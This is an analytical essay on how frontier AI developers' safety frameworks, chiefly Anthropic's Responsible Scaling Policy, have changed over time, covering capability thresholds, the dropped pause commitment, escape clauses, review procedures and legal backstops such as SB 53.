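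Five days after METR's reports came out, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. The declaration appears in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its preparations to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said it based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one a trend.

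The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so the company did not have to wait for proof. This wording is sensible because test scores measure finished models, and by the time they show a doubling, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously recognised such an acceleration only after it happened.

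A forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

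Still, the company declared a threshold met when its own data would have let it wait. Karnofsky had argued that people report such findings more honestly when the consequences are less drastic, and under the 2026 policy this finding no longer triggered an unconditional pause. The case fits his argument, but METR's scrutiny and the legal risk of misleading investors may also have encouraged candour. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models anyway.

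### Why passing a biology test proves little

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biological weapons tests that the company could run quickly and easily. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low, but that the results were not enough to show that the risk was high, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity".

Quick tests mostly measure knowledge. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to help a novice grow one. But someone who has never worked in a laboratory also has to notice when an experiment is going wrong, and even a model that answers every question may be little help with that.

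A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a test loses its value. Suppose evaluators think a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that every dangerous model would pass the test. If only 10 per cent of harmless models pass, a pass raises their estimate to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71 per cent. If models' general knowledge then improves so much that 90 per cent of harmless models pass the same test, a pass raises the estimate only to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 22 per cent, barely above the original 20 per cent.

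Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but reported only that the results remained ambiguous and gave no figures. It blamed in particular the time such studies take, because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Finding little benefit from last year's model therefore can't rule out a large benefit from this year's, although finding a large benefit is more useful because a newer model will probably help at least as much.

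Despite the ambiguity, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without having shown that a model had crossed the threshold. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. The uncertainty was a bigger obstacle to this, because "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for asking others to take on the burden of acting.

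The wording of this threshold has held up better than the tests for it. Its description of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training is identical in versions 3.1 and 3.4. Anthropic did rewrite a neighbouring threshold in May 2026, the one for novel weapons:

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Take the place of scarce, world-leading specialists for a well-resourced team |
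| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new version requires less harm but a more specific and probably greater ability, so a model could cross either threshold without crossing the other. This is a problem for any rule that lets a developer tighten a threshold freely but requires consent to loosen it, because a reviewer could not easily classify this change as tightening or loosening.

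A fixed baseline may help the new wording last. Anthropic compares what a team could do with the model to what the same team could do with only the best AI of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model would look less dangerous merely because the previous one was already helpful.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025 the company kept only the high and critical levels, stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, and added a category for AI self-improvement. A model could reach the critical level in that category by cutting the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeping it there for several months.

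Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research. Later versions refer to AI progress as a whole. In Anthropic's example of 9-fold growth, tripling the pace of improvement in methods exactly doubles the pace of overall progress, so Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds may have been closer than they looked. A company whose pace of progress had doubled would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but still been far below OpenAI's critical level.

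The companies have also disagreed about which dangers need a threshold. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. If a legislature had copied either company's list into law in early 2025, that list would have no longer matched the company's own by the end of the year.

OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity has lasted better. When the company announced in September 2026 that Astra had met the threshold, it described the threshold in terms very similar to those in the April 2025 version. Testers can measure a model's ability to break into well-defended systems more directly than its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They can give the model a copy of real software on an isolated computer and see whether it breaks in, without harming anyone or waiting months for the result.

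## Whether general duties and procedures last, and whether they bind

General duties should age better than detailed rules. Anthropic replaced most of its detailed testing rules after thirteen months. Its broadest promise was a general duty not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise lasted sixteen months longer than the testing rules, until Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

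### The promise to pause and its exceptions

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying new models whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for those models. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy allowed substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and explain itself publicly as far as it could.

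In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' models as part of the background risk when judging how dangerous its own model was, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. Even if a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, it would still be unacceptable for Anthropic's to pose one.

The second version, in October 2024, allowed much of what the footnote had ruled out. An escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and at serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

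A model can fail the original standard and pass the later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company accepts at most a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, and that a rival has released an unsafe model that carries a 2 per cent chance. The company's own unsafe model would also carry a 2 per cent chance if it were the only one in the world, so it fails the original standard. But people who want to misuse such a model can already use the rival's, so a second one might raise the total only to 2.05 per cent. That increase is below the company's limit, so the model passes the later standard. A third company and then a fourth can make the same calculation, and none of them has much reason to fix its own model first.

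### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic removed the promise before it ever had to choose between pausing and using the escape clause. It cited a collective action problem, arguing that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

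This reason concerns cost and competition more than outdated technical content. No discovery between 2023 and 2026 made the idea of acceptable risk obsolete. Technical limits did play some part. Williams and Freund note Karnofsky's claim that the highest standards of security for model weights are not currently possible. But the promise already required the company to wait if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic objected to waiting while its competitors went ahead.

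General wording therefore protected the promise from new knowledge, but not from the burden of keeping it. Tsebelis expects amendments to concentrate on provisions that restrict what governments can do, and a general provision can be as restrictive as a detailed one. But some technical wording stayed almost unchanged in the rewrite, including the threshold for helping novices to make biological weapons.

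Gaps in the technical lists matter more without the general duty. The rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this. The old promise covered any model "capable of causing catastrophic harm", so it would have applied to a model that could cause a catastrophe by cyberattack, even if the lists didn't mention cyberattacks. Anthropic may still discuss such a danger in its Risk Reports, but the policy does not require it to.

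### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund published their assessment through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but the views are their own. They were rather negative about the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it.

They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, and keeping it would have credibly signalled that the company thought the danger was serious. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic publishes a report admitting to unacceptable risk and then justifying the release. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their promises without adopting its new disclosures.

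Their main argument for dropping the promise compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused when necessary and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise and explain why. The loss troubled them less than it did some critics because they already thought a pause was unlikely. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in force.

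This is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, but the three options leave out narrower duties that the company could keep. Williams and Freund suggest some themselves, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, since only regulation could make its competitors pause too.

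### A delay without a promise

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic nevertheless delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no security incident had prompted the delay and called it very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

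A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it. By November it expected future models to help double the rate of progress, roughly the point at which version 2.2 of its old policy required security against theft by state-level attackers. That policy could have required Anthropic to wait until the security was ready, however long that took.

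The delay may have been less costly than Anthropic had feared. Its shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay accompanied by a rising share price probably doesn't meet that condition.

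Anthropic still has some conditional commitments to delay. It must delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This commitment will seldom apply if leading companies are only months apart. Anthropic must also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it cannot match them, but not if even one of those competitors lacks such measures.

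Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This duty is very general, and whether it applies depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

### Which procedures survived

Anthropic's procedures have lasted better than its general promise:

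| Procedure | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Oversees the commitments and reports to the board each quarter | Also approves training and release decisions and interprets the policy | Keeps these powers |
| Staff reporting | A promise to set up a channel later | Anonymous reports to the officer, with protection from retaliation | A choice of recipients and quarterly updates to the board |
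| Outside review of compliance | None yet | About once a year | About once a year, plus review of some Risk Reports |
| Publication | Test results where possible | Summaries of reports on released models | Risk Reports every three to six months, including some unreleased models |
| Policy changes | Board approval, with changes published beforehand | The same | Board approval, with changes published by the day they take effect |
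| Preparing for a pause | Financial planning | Drills | No equivalent |

Anthropic strengthened the reporting channels most. Staff can now choose among several recipients for their reports, including an executive who does not report to the responsible officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. In March 2026, it also published a policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

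Other changes loosened some duties and tightened others. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, they inform both bodies promptly after approving a Risk Report. However, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must now approve the report themselves. Version 3.4 also lacks version 2.2's promise to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the basic level.

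Access to the full reports widened and then narrowed. Under version 2.2, most staff could see only summaries. Version 3.0 gave all staff with regular clearance the unredacted Risk Reports, but since July Anthropic has been required to show them to only 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly redacted version. A fixed number of readers can mean less as a company grows, much as a fixed sum of money is worth less after inflation. 200 people are 10% of a company of 2,000 but 1% of a company of 20,000.

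Anthropic kept the procedures that let it continue developing models while other people monitor it, and dropped those that prepared it to stop. By version 2.2, its governance commitments no longer included financial planning for a pause, although the promise to pause was still in force. The remaining procedures may have lasted partly because they are cheap. A Risk Report takes staff time, while a long pause could cost billions of dollars. The fact that these procedures lasted is therefore weak evidence that they restrain the company much.

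### Who interprets and who amends

Constitutions usually separate the power to interpret from the power to amend. Courts decide what a general duty requires, while legislators or voters change the detailed rules. When Germany's constitutional court ruled against the government's climate fund, for example, ministers could not override the ruling by announcing a different reading of the debt brake.

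Under a voluntary framework, the company both interprets its own rules and changes them. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it would resolve unintended ambiguities according to the judgment of its chief executive or responsible officer. Under version 3.4, the officer still makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The chief executive and the officer also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and propose changes to the policy, which the board approves.

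An episode from November shows how much can depend on interpretation. An outsider must review a heavily redacted Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. As Zinner recounts, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold based on its expected progress, not on any current model. Whether its next report needs an outside review could depend on whether that declaration counts as a conclusion about a particular model. The Trust can request a review either way.

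This is why the same words can bind a government but hardly bind a firm. Judges outside the government's control decide which punishments are cruel, but a company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" decides for itself what is acceptable. The company must at least publish an amendment to escape a technical rule, though it needs no outsider's consent.

California's SB 53 partly separates the power to write a developer's framework from the power to interpret it. The state's attorney general can act against a large developer that does not follow its own framework, so a court may eventually have to decide what a framework means, although the developer can still rewrite it before then.

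### Following every step and releasing the model anyway

Critics of procedural commitments can point out that a company could follow all of them and still make a dangerous decision. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would not have to believe the decision was safe. Suppose its staff conclude that a new model could help terrorists cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards, but that competitors' models are nearly as dangerous. Anthropic must then acknowledge the danger in the Risk Report, compare the models, set out the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the board and the Trust approve the report, the company can publish it with redactions and release the model. The outsider who checks compliance each year would find nothing wrong, because that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

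An outside review of the report might also come too late. Anthropic can give reviewers the report up to a week after sending it to the board and the Trust, and it asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments could appear 37 days after the directors received the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have these reviews finished before the directors see the report, but it has not committed to this.

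Defenders of procedures reply that disclosure makes a dangerous decision harder to take. At least 200 employees would know the full reasoning, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Job applicants may care too. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

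Public goals also seem to get work done. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a non-binding goal the company set in February, which was to find weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, but it reported success in October. Because the company chose the goal and judged the result itself, this one success is limited evidence.

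Disclosure makes a bad decision more expensive but does not prevent it. If releasing a model is worth $5 billion to a company and the public reaction would cost it $1 billion, the company still gains by releasing it. The reaction also depends on what outsiders can see, and Anthropic redacted even METR's November assessment. Williams and Freund observe that the company largely evaluates its own work.

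A stronger reply is that disclosure can lead to rules that bind everyone. According to Williams and Freund, companies' voluntary frameworks became a basis for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic may still rewrite its framework, but it can no longer stop publishing one, because California requires large developers to have one. This voluntary procedure became a legal duty within about two years, but the promise to pause never became law.

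### What would make a commitment hard to remove

A general duty lasts better when someone outside the company interprets it. Courts already interpret the duty to take reasonable care, which companies cannot amend. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take such care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is not enough by itself. Courts usually award damages only after someone has suffered harm, which is little use against a catastrophe.

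Outside experts working inside the company could object earlier. Anthropic has begun working with such experts, called embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require them. They can see more than someone who reads a redacted report. But the arrangement is still voluntary at Anthropic, and evaluators who see a problem do not necessarily have the power to stop a release.

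Advance notice of a change would give staff, customers and regulators time to object. Anthropic used to promise to publish changes before they took effect, but now it can publish them the same day. If it had been required to give 90 days' notice before loosening a safeguard, the security standard it narrowed in May 2025 would have stayed in force until August. Until then, the company would have had to protect against more of its own insiders or delay the model that needed the safeguards. It could still have tightened the standard immediately.

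Requiring notice only delays a determined company, so a lasting commitment also needs the consent of someone other than management. At Anthropic, the obvious candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, reproduces the company's 2023 description of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who would elect most of the board within four years. The trustees could eventually influence policy changes through the directors they choose. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust deserves much confidence, given its membership and Anthropic's past conduct.

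The trustees already have a veto over the choice of outside reviewers and over Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors. But the board can change the policy itself after only consulting them, so it could remove both vetoes against their wishes. South Africa's drafters closed a similar gap by protecting the amendment rule as strongly as the founding values. Anthropic could do the same by requiring the Trust's consent to any change that reduces the Trust's powers.
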